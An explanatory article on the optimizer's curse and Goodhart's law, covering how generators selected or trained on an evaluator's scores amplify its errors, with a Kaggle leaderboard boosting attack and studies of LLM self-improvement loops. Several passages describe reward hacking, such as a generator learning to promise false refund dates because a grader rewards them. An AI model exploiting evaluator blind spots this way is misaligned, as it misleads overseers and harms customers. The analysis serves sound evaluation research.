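# Directed search and shared blind spots: how AI generators amplify the errors of the evaluators that select their output

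## Picking the best of many independent options

Many AI systems produce their output by trial and selection. For example, a language model might write a hundred answers to a question, a second program scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Developers do the same on a larger scale when they train twenty versions of a model and release the one that does best on a test. The system that produces the candidates is the generator, and whatever scores them is the evaluator. The evaluator may be a test set, a trained model or a sample of customers. A candidate's true value is what the chooser wants from it but cannot observe directly when choosing.

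Scores contain errors, so picking the highest-scoring candidate favours those the evaluator happens to overrate. Decision analysts and statisticians have studied this effect mostly for candidates that arise independently of the evaluator. In AI systems, the generator and evaluator are often not independent. Developers tune the generator on the evaluator's scores, or they use a generator and evaluator so similar that the evaluator tends to miss the mistakes the generator tends to make. Either practice can increase the error in the winning candidate's score, and the independent case is the baseline for measuring that increase.

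Take a firm that wants a standard reply for customers who ask when their refund will arrive. It has an AI write 1,000 drafts, scores each one, and adopts the draft with the highest score. The true value of a draft is how well it would serve customers if the firm used it for years. Suppose for now that the AI wrote every draft separately, without access to any score, and that a draft's quality has no bearing on the size or direction of its scoring error. Then for each draft

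score = true value + error.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose also that the evaluator's errors average zero for each draft. The score of a randomly chosen draft would then be right on average, but the winning draft's score is too high on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this excess the optimizer's curse.

Their simplest example has three options, all with a true value of zero. Each score is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The expected top score is 0.85. The top score is negative only when all three scores are, which happens one time in eight. Someone who takes the winning score at face value will therefore overestimate the option's value by 0.85 standard deviations on average, even though none of the three scores is biased on its own.

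The effect does not depend on the normal curve. Ben-Haim (2019) proves this in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* by comparing the winner with the truly best option. The winner's score is at least as high as the best option's score, because otherwise it would not have won. The winner's true value is at most as high as the best option's true value. So the winner's score exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's score exceeds its own. The best option's excess averages zero, because which option is truly best was settled before scoring, so the winner's excess averages zero or more.

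Options of equal value are the worst case, because their scores differ only through error. With true values of −1, 0 and 1 and the same errors as before, the expected disappointment drops to 0.54 and the chooser finds the best option 73 percent of the time. With true values of −3, 0 and 3, the figures are 0.07 and 98 percent. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports these figures. The original article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation, so it overstated how quickly the curse fades as the true values spread apart.

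The curse comes from differences in error between options, so an error that affects every option equally does not contribute to it. Smith and Winkler show this with two options of equal value, each of whose scores is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one score is too high, in which case the chooser picks an option with an inflated score. If the errors are always the same, the chance is 50 percent and the winner's score is right on average. In the refund case, a grader that adds two points to every draft distorts all the scores but does not change the ranking.

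### How much of a high score is real

Some of the 1,000 drafts are better than others, so part of the winner's score reflects real quality. The size of that part depends on how much the true values vary compared with the errors.

If an option's true value and the error in its score are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The expected highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24. (SAS's *Extreme values* (2019), a tutorial from the statistical software company, gets 3.2 by simulation and 3.26 from a large-sample approximation.) Multiplying by the scores' standard deviation gives an expected top score of about 4.58. Because value and error have the same distribution and count equally in the score, each contributes half of that on average, or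 about 2.29.

The same reasoning works for unequal spreads. Say the true values have three times the variance of the errors. A normal quantity with variance 3 behaves exactly like the sum of three independent normal quantities with variance 1, so the score is a sum of four identical pieces, and three of them belong to the true value. Given the total, each piece supplies a quarter of it on average, and the true value supplies three quarters. In general, with scores counted from the average of the pool,

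expected true value = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)).

Regression gives the same formula. The slope of true value on score is their covariance divided by the variance of the score. Because the error is independent of the value, the covariance is Var(value), and the variance of the score is the sum in the denominator. When value and error are normally distributed, the regression line gives the exact conditional expectation of true value given the score. The formula also holds for the winner. Because the drafts are independent, the 999 losing scores add no information about the winner's true value once the firm knows the winner's score.

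Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, apply this share to A/B tests, in which a firm randomly assigns customers to different versions of a message or page and compares the results. They pull each version's average towards the average of all versions, keeping only the fraction of the difference that the formula gives, and they credit the idea to Smith and Winkler. The method requires a value for the variance of the true values. Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions in the Bayesian version are supposed to come from. Berman and colleagues estimate the variance from the experiment itself and concede that the estimate is noisy when there are few versions, which is less of a problem for a firm with 1,000 drafts.

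They also distinguish quantities that are easy to confuse. In the refund example, the winning draft's score exceeds that draft's true value by 2.29, but exceeds the true value of the best draft in the pool, about 3.24, by only 1.34. The difference between these two gaps, 0.95, is the regret, or what the firm loses by adopting the top-scoring draft instead of the truly best one.

The curse makes the firm overestimate how well its reply will do, but the firm still chose well. The share in the formula is the same positive number at every score, so expected true value rises in a straight line with the score. A draft that scores 4.6 is worth 2.3 on average and one that scores 4.0 is worth 2.0, so no rule based only on the scores can do better than picking the highest. The blog post *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* makes this point with the same two distributions. A draft with a true value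 of 2.29 is better than about 99 in 100 of its rivals.

That conclusion depends more on the assumptions than the curse itself does. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out what happens to the winner's true value under different error distributions when true values have an upper and a lower limit. The winner's true value climbs towards the upper limit as the pool grows if the errors are normal. But if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but far more common than the normal curve allows, it eventually falls back to the pool's average, because an enormous score is then more likely to come from a freak error than from a good draft with an ordinary error.

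Selection can also fail when errors are normally distributed, if their size depends on quality. Suppose 500 of the drafts are good, with a true value of 1 and errors of standard deviation 1, and 500 are bad, with a true value of −1 and errors of standard deviation 3. Score and true value still have a positive correlation of about 0.41 across the whole pool, and the odds are nearly four to one that a draft scoring 1 is good. But about five of the bad drafts will score above 6, and almost certainly none of the good ones will, so the winner is nearly always bad. Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which selection from a large enough pool does worse than picking at random. In one of their simulated pools where selection failed, the score's ranking accuracy was still 0.83, so an evaluator can be fairly accurate on average even when its highest scores are misleading.

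### Errors that a second measurement removes, and errors that it repeats

Suppose the firm pairs each draft with 50 customer messages from its archive and has an AI grade how well the draft answers them. Some draft will happen to suit those 50 messages better than it suits customer messages in general, so its score will be too high. This error is measurement noise, which changes each time the firm scores the draft on new data.

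Suppose also that the grader gives a higher rating to replies that promise the money within three days, although the firm's payments take ten. The promise reads well, and the grader can't check it against the payment records. The inflated rating comes from the draft's wording, so it will recur whatever messages the firm uses. This is systematic evaluator error, which depends on the option's features and which the same evaluator repeats at every measurement.

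Systematic errors enter the formula just as noise does, as long as they follow the normal curve and vary across drafts independently of true value. The distinction therefore makes no difference during selection, but it matters when the firm checks the winner. If the variance of the true values stays at 1 and the error variance is split into 0.5 of noise and 0.5 of systematic error, the winner's expected score of 4.58 consists of 2.29 of true value, 1.15 of systematic error and 1.15 of noise (the parts do not quite add up because of rounding). If the firm scores the winner again, the result depends on what it changes between the two measurements.

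| How the firm scores the winner again | Expected score | Excess over true value |
|---|---|---|
| Same grader, same 50 messages | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| Same grader, new messages | 3.44 | 1.15 |
| Grader with unrelated systematic errors, new messages | 2.29 | 0 |

The middle row is the most misleading. The score falls by a quarter, as anyone who knows about the optimizer's curse would expect, so the firm may conclude that the new figure is no longer inflated, when it still contains half of the original excess.

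When the error is all noise, fresh data solves the problem. The standard method is sample splitting, which means choosing the winner on one part of the data and estimating its value on the other. Berman and colleagues note that this eliminates the bias but leaves less data for each step, which makes the choice less reliable. Cross-fitting recovers some of the loss by swapping the two parts, repeating the procedure and averaging the results. In their simulations, cross-fitting removed bias best when the versions were close in true value, while the uncorrected average did best when the versions differed widely. These methods assume that the data measure the outcome the firm cares about. That may be close enough to true if customers report whether the reply solved their problem, but it is a much less safe assumption with two kinds of automated evaluator.

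Developers train a reward model on pairs of outputs in which people, or another model standing in for them, have marked the one they prefer. Training adjusts the reward model until it tends to give the preferred output the higher score. A standard reward model gives the same score every time it sees the same customer message and the same reply, so its error on that reply is entirely systematic, and the firm learns nothing by running it again.

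An AI judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions to grade an output or compare two of them. Its verdicts can vary from run to run because language models usually pick their words partly at random. The firm can average out this variation by asking several times, but averaging doesn't correct errors the judge makes consistently, such as missing the wrong payment date.

Selection and training both change which outputs a customer sees. Researchers mostly measure both changes on the same scale, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far the distribution of selected or trained outputs has moved from the original generator's. It is calculated by taking the natural logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one, then averaging over the new distribution. The result is in units called nats, and an unchanged generator scores zero. If the generator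 used to promise a date in half of its drafts and now does so in all of them, with nothing else altered, the divergence is the logarithm of 2, or 0.69 nats. If it used to do so in a tenth of them, the divergence is 2.3 nats. The KL divergence doesn't measure whether the change was for the better.

### Goodhart's law and errors without an adversary

Researchers often discuss this subject under the name Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the phenomenon by mechanism.

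In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, choosing by an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's error. The optimizer's curse is an example of this effect, which Manheim and Garrabrant hold occurs with any inexact measure.

In the extremal form, selection favors extreme cases, where the measure no longer relates to the goal as it did in ordinary ones. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is stronger than it was designed to measure. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* gives an arithmetical example, in which each whole number from 0 to 1,000 is scored by its size, but its true value is the remainder after division by 1,000. The score is exactly right for every number except 1,000, which has a true value of 0 but is always selected because it has the highest score.

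The adversarial form requires another agent with a different goal, who exploits the measure, like a programmer whose pay depends on lines of code and who writes a script to churn out useless ones. (There is also a causal form, in which the chooser's own intervention breaks the link between measure and goal.)

An error is targeted if the candidates hit the evaluator's weak points more often than independent drafts of the same quality would. This can happen without any agent that has a goal of its own, so "adversarial" is a poor word for much of what happens between AI generators and evaluators. If developers tune the refund generator on the grader's scores, promises of payment within three days will become more frequent because they raise the score, whether or not anything in the generator represents the grader or aims to mislead it. A generator trained on much the same text as the grader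 may make that promise even without tuning.

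## What makes a search directed, and how much more error it can find

When drafts are independent, the error in the winning score grows slowly with the size of the pool. The largest error averages about 3.24 standard deviations among 1,000 drafts of equal quality and about 4.86 among a million. A search can find much larger errors if the scores of earlier drafts influence how the generator writes later ones.

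A search of this kind is directed. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give a formal definition for machine learning competitions, where entrants submit predictions, see a score and submit again. Each candidate is a function of all the earlier candidates and their scores:

candidate t = A(candidate 1, score 1, …, candidate t−1, score t−1).

A is the procedure the searcher follows. In best-of-n, the chooser draws n independent outputs and keeps the top scorer, so A ignores the scores until the final choice. A can be a person's habits as well as a program. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that once a competition team changes its model in response to a score on held-out data, the model depends on those data, and the usual guarantee that the score is a fair estimate no longer applies.

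### Forms of directed search

Some directed searches use very little information from each score. For example, the firm could have the AI write its refund replies without feedback, score them, and then assemble one new reply from the sentences the high-scoring drafts have in common, so that the scores influence only that last reply.

A search is more directed when the AI rewrites the best draft so far. In each round, it writes variations on that draft, and the best variation becomes the starting point for the next round. If a draft won an early round because it promised the money within three days, later drafts based on it will probably make the same promise.

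A search can also follow a gradient, the list of slopes that measure how much the score changes with each feature of the reply. A firm with access to the evaluator's internals can calculate these slopes directly. Otherwise it can estimate them by changing one feature at a time and scoring the result. It then changes all the features together, each in proportion to its slope.

Developers can also train the generator with reinforcement learning, which uses the scores to adjust its parameters so that high-scoring replies become more probable. The effect remains after the search ends, so the trained generator will promise payment within three days to new customers whose messages were not used in training.

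A generator can become skilled without ever receiving a score from the firm's evaluator, for example by learning from thousands of good support replies. Any blind spots it shares with the evaluator then come from similar training text, not from feedback.

A more skilled generator can still worsen the optimizer's curse by producing drafts that are more equal in quality. If the variance of the true values among 1,000 drafts falls from 1 to 0.25 while the variance of the errors stays at 1, the winner's score exceeds its true value by 2.90 on average, up from 2.29. On average, only a fifth of the winner's lead over the pool's mean score comes from higher quality. But as long as the errors are independent of each other and of quality, the average excess cannot pass 3.24, however skilled the generator is.

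### A limit on the error in any chosen score

Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a limit that covers every method of choosing, directed or not. It depends on the mutual information between the choice and the errors, written I. This is the amount, in nats, by which knowing the chosen option reduces uncertainty about the errors in the scores. If each option's error averages zero and has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

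expected error in the chosen option's score ≤ σ√(2I).

The proof uses the KL divergence to compare two distributions of a draft's error, one over all possible scorings and one over only the scorings in which that draft wins. If winning shifts the average error by Δ, then with tails of this kind the divergence is at least Δ²/(2σ²) nats. The mutual information I is at least the average of these divergences, so the average of Δ² is at most 2σ²I, and the average of Δ is at most √(2σ²I).

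If the firm picks the highest-scoring of m independent drafts of equal quality, each draft is equally likely to win, so I is the natural logarithm of m and the limit is σ√(2 log m). For 1,000 drafts the limit is 3.72 standard deviations and the actual figure is 3.24. The proportional gap closes as m grows. In the refund pool the excess was only 2.29, because quality helped to decide the winner and so the choice carried less information about the errors.

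Selection based on information unrelated to scoring error creates no bias. For example, the firm can throw out every draft longer than 200 words without biasing the remaining scores, provided length has nothing to do with scoring error. Russo and Zou give the example of a researcher who picks the biological marker with the highest variance in a sample and reports its mean. When the data are normally distributed, a sample's variance and its mean are independent, so the reported mean is right on average.

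The limit can also be far above the actual bias. If a rule uses the error in one draft's score to decide which of the other drafts to adopt, the choice carries a lot of information about the errors, but the bias is zero because the adopted draft's own error did not affect the choice.

In a directed search, the cap on the information I depends on how many different replies the search could have ended with, so I can exceed log m, the cap for m independent drafts. Suppose the final reply depends on k earlier scores, and the search uses only whether each score was above or below average. There are 2^k possible patterns of results, so I can be as high as k log 2, or about 0.69k. The limit on the error then grows with √k, compared with √(log k) for independent drafts. Russo and Zou show that in any search with several steps, each new score adds its own amount of information to the total.

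The theorem was meant for measurement noise, but it also covers systematic errors if we treat the firm's grader as one draw from all the graders the firm might have trained. Then σ measures how much those graders' scores for a given draft differ. The limit does not cover a mistake that all of them would make.

### The boosting attack

Blum and Hardt describe a search that makes use of this extra room. The setting is a competition of the sort hosted by the company Kaggle. Entrants predict the labels of test cases, and a public leaderboard shows their accuracy on some of the cases while the organizer holds back the rest for the final ranking. Suppose the labels are zeros and ones, and an entrant has no idea which cases have which. The attack has three steps:

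1. Submit k lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50 percent.
3. For each case, enter the label that most of the kept lists give, and submit the result.

Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 labels and the entrant makes 500 random submissions. The accuracy of a random submission has a standard deviation of 0.5/√4,000, or 0.79 percentage points. The best of 500 is on average about 3.04 standard deviations above chance, so an entrant who keeps the top submission can expect a score of 52.4 percent.

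The vote does much better. About 250 lists remain after the second step, and they score 50.63 percent on average, so about 126.6 of their guesses on a typical case are right. That number varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 7.9. The average is 1.6 guesses, or 0.2 standard deviations, above the 125 needed for a tie, which gives the majority a 57.9 percent chance of being right. The final list therefore scores 7.9 points above chance on the leaderboard. Finding one that good by luck would take roughly 10^23 independent random lists.

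| Random submissions | Best single list, points above chance | Majority vote, points above chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 500 | 2.4 | 7.9 |
| 2,000 | 2.7 | 15.5 |

With n labels and k submissions, the error in the best single list grows in proportion to √(log k / n). The error in the vote grows in proportion to √(k/n), until the vote scores so far above chance that the growth slows. The two errors are nearly equal after ten submissions, but after 2,000 the vote's error is almost six times as large. The search needs very little direction to do this, since the lists are random and only the last submission, the vote, depends on the scores.

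Lists that score below chance are useful too, because reversing every guess in such a list makes it score above chance. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) includes a short program that does this. Using all 500 lists raises the expected gain to about 11 points. This is about half of Russo and Zou's limit, which is just under 21 points for a search that uses one yes-or-no result from each of 500 scores.

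No other strategy could do much better as k and n grow. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) proves this by counting. A leaderboard with n labels can return n + 1 different scores, so an entrant with a fixed strategy can reach at most (n + 1)^k different candidates after k submissions. The logarithm of that number is k log(n + 1), so the largest error is at most of order √(k log(n + 1) / n).

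Blum and Hardt also simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The leaderboard score kept improving with more submissions, while the error rate on the other 8,000 labels stayed near one half. The whole gain was measurement noise, so fresh labels were enough to expose it.

### One step in the right direction

Systematic errors can add up in the same way. Suppose a refund reply has d features that the generator can turn up or down, such as its length, its warmth and how soon it promises the money, and that the grader's error rises in a straight line with some combination of them. The generator starts from an ordinary reply and makes a change of fixed total size. The resulting change in the error is

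size of the change × steepest slope × cosine of the angle between the change and the steepest direction.

A step along the gradient of the error has a cosine of 1 with that gradient. For a step in a random direction, the cosine averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d, because the step is spread over d dimensions and only one of them matters. The best of n random steps therefore gains about √(2 ln n / d) times as much as a gradient step of the same length.

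With 1,000 features, the formula gives the best of 1,000 random steps 12 percent of the gradient step's gain in error. The exact figure of 3.24 standard deviations for the best of 1,000 gives 10 percent, so one gradient step gains as much error as ten steps that are each the best of 1,000 random ones. Reaching even half of the gradient step's gain would require choosing the best of more than 10^60 random steps. The gap is much smaller with fewer features. With only ten, the best of 1,000 random steps gains about four fifths as much as the gradient step. The formula assumes many features, so it fails in this case and gives more than 100 percent.

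Finding the direction can take almost as few scorings as 1,000 random steps. If the grader always gives the same reply the same score, the firm can measure all the slopes with 1,001 scorings, one for the original reply and one for each of 1,000 versions with a single feature changed. Russo and Zou give the equivalent example for noise. An analyst measures each component of an average whose true value is zero in every direction, then picks the direction in which the average happens to be largest. With k components and n samples, the error is of order σ√(k/n).

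Real replies are made of words, so a writer cannot change them by arbitrarily small amounts, and no grader's error stays linear indefinitely. Training comes closer to the idealized picture than editing does, because it can shift the probability of a phrase by any amount.

### When more error means a worse choice

These calculations show that directed search can find more error. Whether it also makes the score a worse guide to true value is a separate question. The argument that it does has four premises:

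1. The evaluator's errors depend on features of the option.
2. The scores reveal how to change those features so that the error rises.
3. The search can make that change and keep making it.
4. Along the way, true value gains less for each point of error than it does among independent drafts, or it falls.

Systematic errors meet the first condition by definition. Measurement noise meets it only while the firm reuses the same customer messages, because with new messages the noise changes each time and the search cannot fit it.

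The second premise needs some care because the firm sees only the score, not the error within it. A search for higher scores therefore picks up error along with value. An evaluator that rounds its scores or withholds some of them makes the direction harder to find. The third premise fails if the generator cannot produce the replies in question, or if its developers limit how far training can move it from the original model.

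The fourth is easy to overlook, but the argument depends on it. Suppose that true value and error are both linear in the same 1,000 features, that their gradients are at right angles, and that each has a standard deviation of 1 across the firm's pool. The best of 1,000 independent drafts has an expected score of 4.58, half of it value and half error. If the firm instead starts from the average draft and moves along the gradient of the score by the typical distance between a draft and the average, the resulting reply scores 44.7, with 22.4 of value and 22.4 of error.

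The firm overestimates this reply by ten times as much, but the reply is also ten times as good. The comparison holds even when the slopes are unequal, because the square of a feature's effect on value adds to both the variance of value in the pool and the gain in value along the gradient, and the same is true of error. True value therefore makes up the same share of the score in both searches, and the formula for independent drafts still gives the right correction. The errors are targeted, since drafts of that quality written without feedback would have had no error on average, but the firm has no reason to regret the search.

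Now suppose that usefulness cannot exceed 5 on this scale, because a reply that has fully answered the question cannot be improved. The best of 1,000 independent drafts has an average usefulness of 2.29, which the ceiling hardly affects. In the directed reply, usefulness stops at 5 while error continues to 22.4, so error makes up 82 percent of the score, up from half without the ceiling. A search that measured the slopes again along the way would put the rest of its movement into error once usefulness reached the ceiling. Error would then reach 31.2, or 86 percent of the score.

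Even then the firm gets a reply worth 5, more than twice as much as the one it would have got from independent drafts, though it is wrong to believe the score. The directed search produces a worse reply only if true value falls in the direction that increases the error. The promised payment date is an example, because each earlier date raises the grader's score and disappoints more customers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, calls a strong version of this argument "Goodhart's curse". A system that optimizes an imperfect measure of human values will tend to end up where the measure is too high, even without intending to exploit it, because extreme scores are unusually likely to be errors. A more capable system searches a larger space and can find smaller flaws. He doubts that a Bayesian correction would solve the problem, since it relies on assumptions about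 how options and errors vary, and a wide enough search will find options for which those assumptions are wrong. An AI that avoids options it is unsure about has the same problem, because the search will favour cases where it is confident and mistaken.

Yudkowsky also admits that nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions under which the curse applies, though one of his examples gives a hint. An AI that maximizes smiles as a stand-in for happiness might fill the world with tiny molecular smiley faces, which are worth nothing. An AI that maximized happiness would also produce more smiles than usual, but nowhere near the maximum. Good outcomes score fairly well in this example, but the highest scores go to worthless ones. This is the harsher form of the fourth premise, and no general theorem can establish it because it depends on the particular evaluator.

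### Why reused test sets often hold up

Machine learning researchers have unintentionally tested this argument for decades by tuning one model after another on the same test sets. If √(k/n) described what happens in practice, popular test sets would have lost their value long ago. Studies that measured the effect have mostly found it to be small, although *The reusable holdout* calls unreliable leaderboards a widely observed phenomenon.

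Blum and Hardt obtained the submissions to a Kaggle competition on predicting the quality of photos. Of the 12,000 test cases, 3,600 public cases counted towards the leaderboard and 8,400 private cases towards the final ranking. Two hundred teams made 1,785 usable submissions. With 3,600 yes-or-no labels, a majority vote over 1,785 random submissions would gain about 15 points on the leaderboard. But the 50 best submissions in the final ranking did slightly worse on the public cases than on the private ones, and random splits of the data could easily produce a difference that small.

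Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, extended the comparison to more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Hardt and Recht report similar results for three standard collections of labelled images. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, researchers built new test sets by repeating the original procedure. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they recovered test images that almost nobody had used. Every model scored lower on the new images. But the models that had done best on the old test sets also did best on the new ones, even though the newer, more accurate models had had the most opportunity to adapt to the old ones. On CIFAR-10, the drop was smaller for the more accurate models.

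The small number of submissions may be part of the explanation in the photo competition. Teams made about nine each on average, and with ten submissions even the boosting attack gains no more than picking the best list. However, some teams will have made many more than nine, and the same explanation can't account for ImageNet.

Blum and Hardt have another explanation, based on the Ladder mechanism, a scoring rule they designed to resist overfitting. The leaderboard shows an entrant a new score only if that score beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. If the margin is one percentage point, the score can improve at most about a hundred times between 0 and 100 percent, no matter how many submissions the entrant makes. The entrant learns only that the other submissions were not improvements, so the total information stays small. With a well-chosen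 margin, the error in the best reported score after k submissions on a test set of n examples is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so this bound depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm.

The rule withholds most of the information the boosting attack needs. In a series of 500 random lists, only about seven will set a new record, even if no margin is required. The entrant learns almost nothing about the rest, and so has very few lists to combine.

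Blum and Hardt suggest that many researchers follow this rule without knowing it, because they look at a test score only to see whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best. Hardt and Recht add that the models people actually build tend to get the same cases right and wrong, so a long series of them covers far fewer possibilities than its length suggests. They doubt that these two explanations are enough. Having many possible labels may also help. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman and Hardt, 2019) proves that the worst possible bias is smaller when a test has many classes, as ImageNet does with 1,000.

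The objection is a good one against the claim that any reuse of scores quickly ruins them, but it carries less weight for AI generators, because much of the protection comes from how people use the scores. A program that trains a generator can use every score, including small differences between two mediocre replies, and doesn't normally wait for a clear new best score before it responds. A determined search can exploit even the Ladder. Hardt shows that an entrant who already knows the labels of some easy cases can deliberately get them wrong at first and then correct a few at a time, so that each submission beats the last and the Ladder keeps releasing new scores. Adding random noise to the released scores neutralizes most of the attack.

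The Kaggle comparisons also test for only one kind of error. The public and private cases come from the same source, so a flaw that runs through the whole collection raises both scores equally. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) lists the criticism that such tests may lead researchers to build models that exploit artifacts in the data. A close match between public and private scores is no evidence against that.

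## Loops that rewrite an option until its score rises

Instead of tuning an AI system by hand, developers can leave the work to a program that rewrites the system's instructions, scores the result on a small set of test items and keeps whatever scores better. The basic loop has four steps:

1. Write several new versions of the current option, called the incumbent.
2. Score them on the same items as the incumbent.
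3. If the best new version beats the incumbent's score, make it the new incumbent.
4. Go back to the first step, with the same items.

Researchers call the rule in the third step greedy acceptance. Suppose the firm can establish from its records, without a grader's opinion, that its current refund reply would have settled 11 of 16 archived cases. A rewrite that would have settled 12 replaces it. That one-case lead amounts to 6.25 percentage points, but a different 16 cases might have reversed the order. The error in this directed search is measurement noise.

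### How far the final score strays

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small open language models from the Qwen family rewrite their own instructions. Most runs began with a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model saw its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). A fixed rule marked each answer right or wrong. Hu and Tang estimated true accuracy on 600 further items per task that were not used in selection.

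The exploratory runs scored every rewrite on the 600 items. The first rewrite of the one-sentence instruction often helped, and on TREC 75 to 100 percent of first-round rewrites were improvements. After that, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites beat the version they were meant to replace, depending on the model and the task. On average, later rewrites lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points.

Their model of a single round uses the same reasoning as the optimizer's curse. Let s be the standard deviation of the rewrites' true effects and e the standard deviation of the noise specific to each rewrite. On fresh items, the best-scoring of K rewrites overstates its gain on average by

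κ × e² / √(s² + e²),

where κ is the expected highest of K standard normal draws, or 1.03 for four rewrites. If s is 7 points and e is 6.8 points with 16 items, the overstatement is 4.9 points. With 256 items e falls to 1.7 points and the overstatement to 0.4.

This figure applies before the loop decides whether to accept the rewrite, and acceptance adds to the bias when most rewrites do harm. If a rewrite lowers accuracy by one standard deviation of the noise, the loop accepts it only when the noise favours it by more than one standard deviation, which happens 16 percent of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.53 standard deviations, so the loop records an average gain of about half a standard deviation for a rewrite that lowered accuracy.

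Hu and Tang then recorded five hypotheses in a dated plan and tested them with new runs and a new set of 600 items. They took the examples of mistakes from a separate pool, so that the number of selection items affected only the scoring. The table gives averages, in percentage points, over eight runs with greedy acceptance. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Task and model size | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 items | Same, 256 items | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 256 items |
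|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7 | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. This reduction was statistically significant in every row except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance. Banking77 is the closest of these tasks to customer support. The 16-item loops raised their own score on it by 12.5 points, while true accuracy stayed about the same. More selection items also led to better instructions on TREC, but Hu and Tang could not detect this effect on GSM8K.

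A good starting point makes the reported progress even less reliable, because less real improvement remains to be found. Hu and Tang started a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from a competent instruction. With 16 items its loops reported gains of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, for true changes of −1.5 and 0.2. (They added half of these runs after seeing the first results, so they treat the pooled figures as exploratory.)

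These errors are large, but they don't show that the loop finds more noise than undirected selection would. After the tenth round of the pre-registered runs, the incumbent's score with 16 items was inflated by 13.6 points more than the starting instruction's. A run tries up to 80 rewrites, and Hu and Tang estimate that the noise in one comparison has a standard deviation of roughly 4 to 11 points. If 80 rewrites were independent and equally good, the highest score among them would be about 2.4 standard deviations too high, or 10 to 27 points.

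The loop makes little use of its scores, which helps explain this. With 16 items, the incumbent changed only 69 times in 32 runs, about twice per run, and the scores of rejected rewrites did not influence later rewrites. In this respect, greedy acceptance is closer to the Ladder than to the boosting attack, which combines information from hundreds of mediocre scores.

### Lock-in

Reusing the same items also limits some of the bias it creates. The error in a measured gain is the error in the new version's score minus the error in the incumbent's. If the incumbent was selected partly because of a lucky score, that luck lowers every challenger's measured gain. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in.

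Suppose the firm's incumbent reply settles 75 percent of refund cases in general. If it settles 12 of the 16 test cases, its score is accurate, and a challenger needs 13 to replace it. A better reply that settles 80 percent of cases has a 60 percent chance of doing so, and a worse one that settles 65 percent has a 13 percent chance. Now suppose the incumbent was lucky and settled 14. A challenger needs 15, and the chances drop to 14 percent for the better reply and 1 percent for the worse one. Lock-in keeps out harmful rewrites but also some good ones. A challenger faces a lower barrier if it keeps the wording that suited the 16 cases, because it benefits from some of the same luck.

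Hu and Tang's results fit this account. With 16 items, scores overstated the gain from rewrites accepted in the first round by 9.1 points on average, close to the 9.0 that the model for fresh items predicted. For rewrites that replaced an already selected incumbent, the average overstatement was 5.2 points, while the same model predicted 9.7. The incumbent's inflation kept growing, but more slowly, averaging 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in the next seven and 13.6 after that.

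Using fresh items in every round would remove the incumbent's accumulated luck, and with it the barrier to accepting new rewrites. If every rewrite is slightly harmful, a loop with fresh items keeps accepting some by chance and loses accuracy each time, while only gains appear in its log. Hu and Tang tried fresh items in one exploratory setting, TREC with 64 items. Over three runs, the loop accepted 33 rewrites, compared with 16 when it reused items, but its true gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This is weak evidence that reuse was the better policy, because there were only three runs and the fresh-item loops also produced fewer valid rewrites per round.

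### Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite

One way to avoid accepting lucky rewrites is to demand stronger evidence. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a test that works like a series of bets. The program compares the rewrite with the current version item by item, skipping items that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with a balance of 1 and bets half of it on the rewrite at each remaining item. A correct answer from the rewrite multiplies the balance by 1.5, and a wrong one halves it. The program accepts the rewrite once the balance reaches 20.

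If the rewrite is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, and a player who starts with 1 has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. The program can therefore check after every item and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The 5 percent limit applies to each rewrite separately, so a run that tests 100 worthless rewrites could still accept five on average. Hu and Tang add that the limit no longer holds if the program first picks the best of several rewrites or reuses items from earlier rounds.

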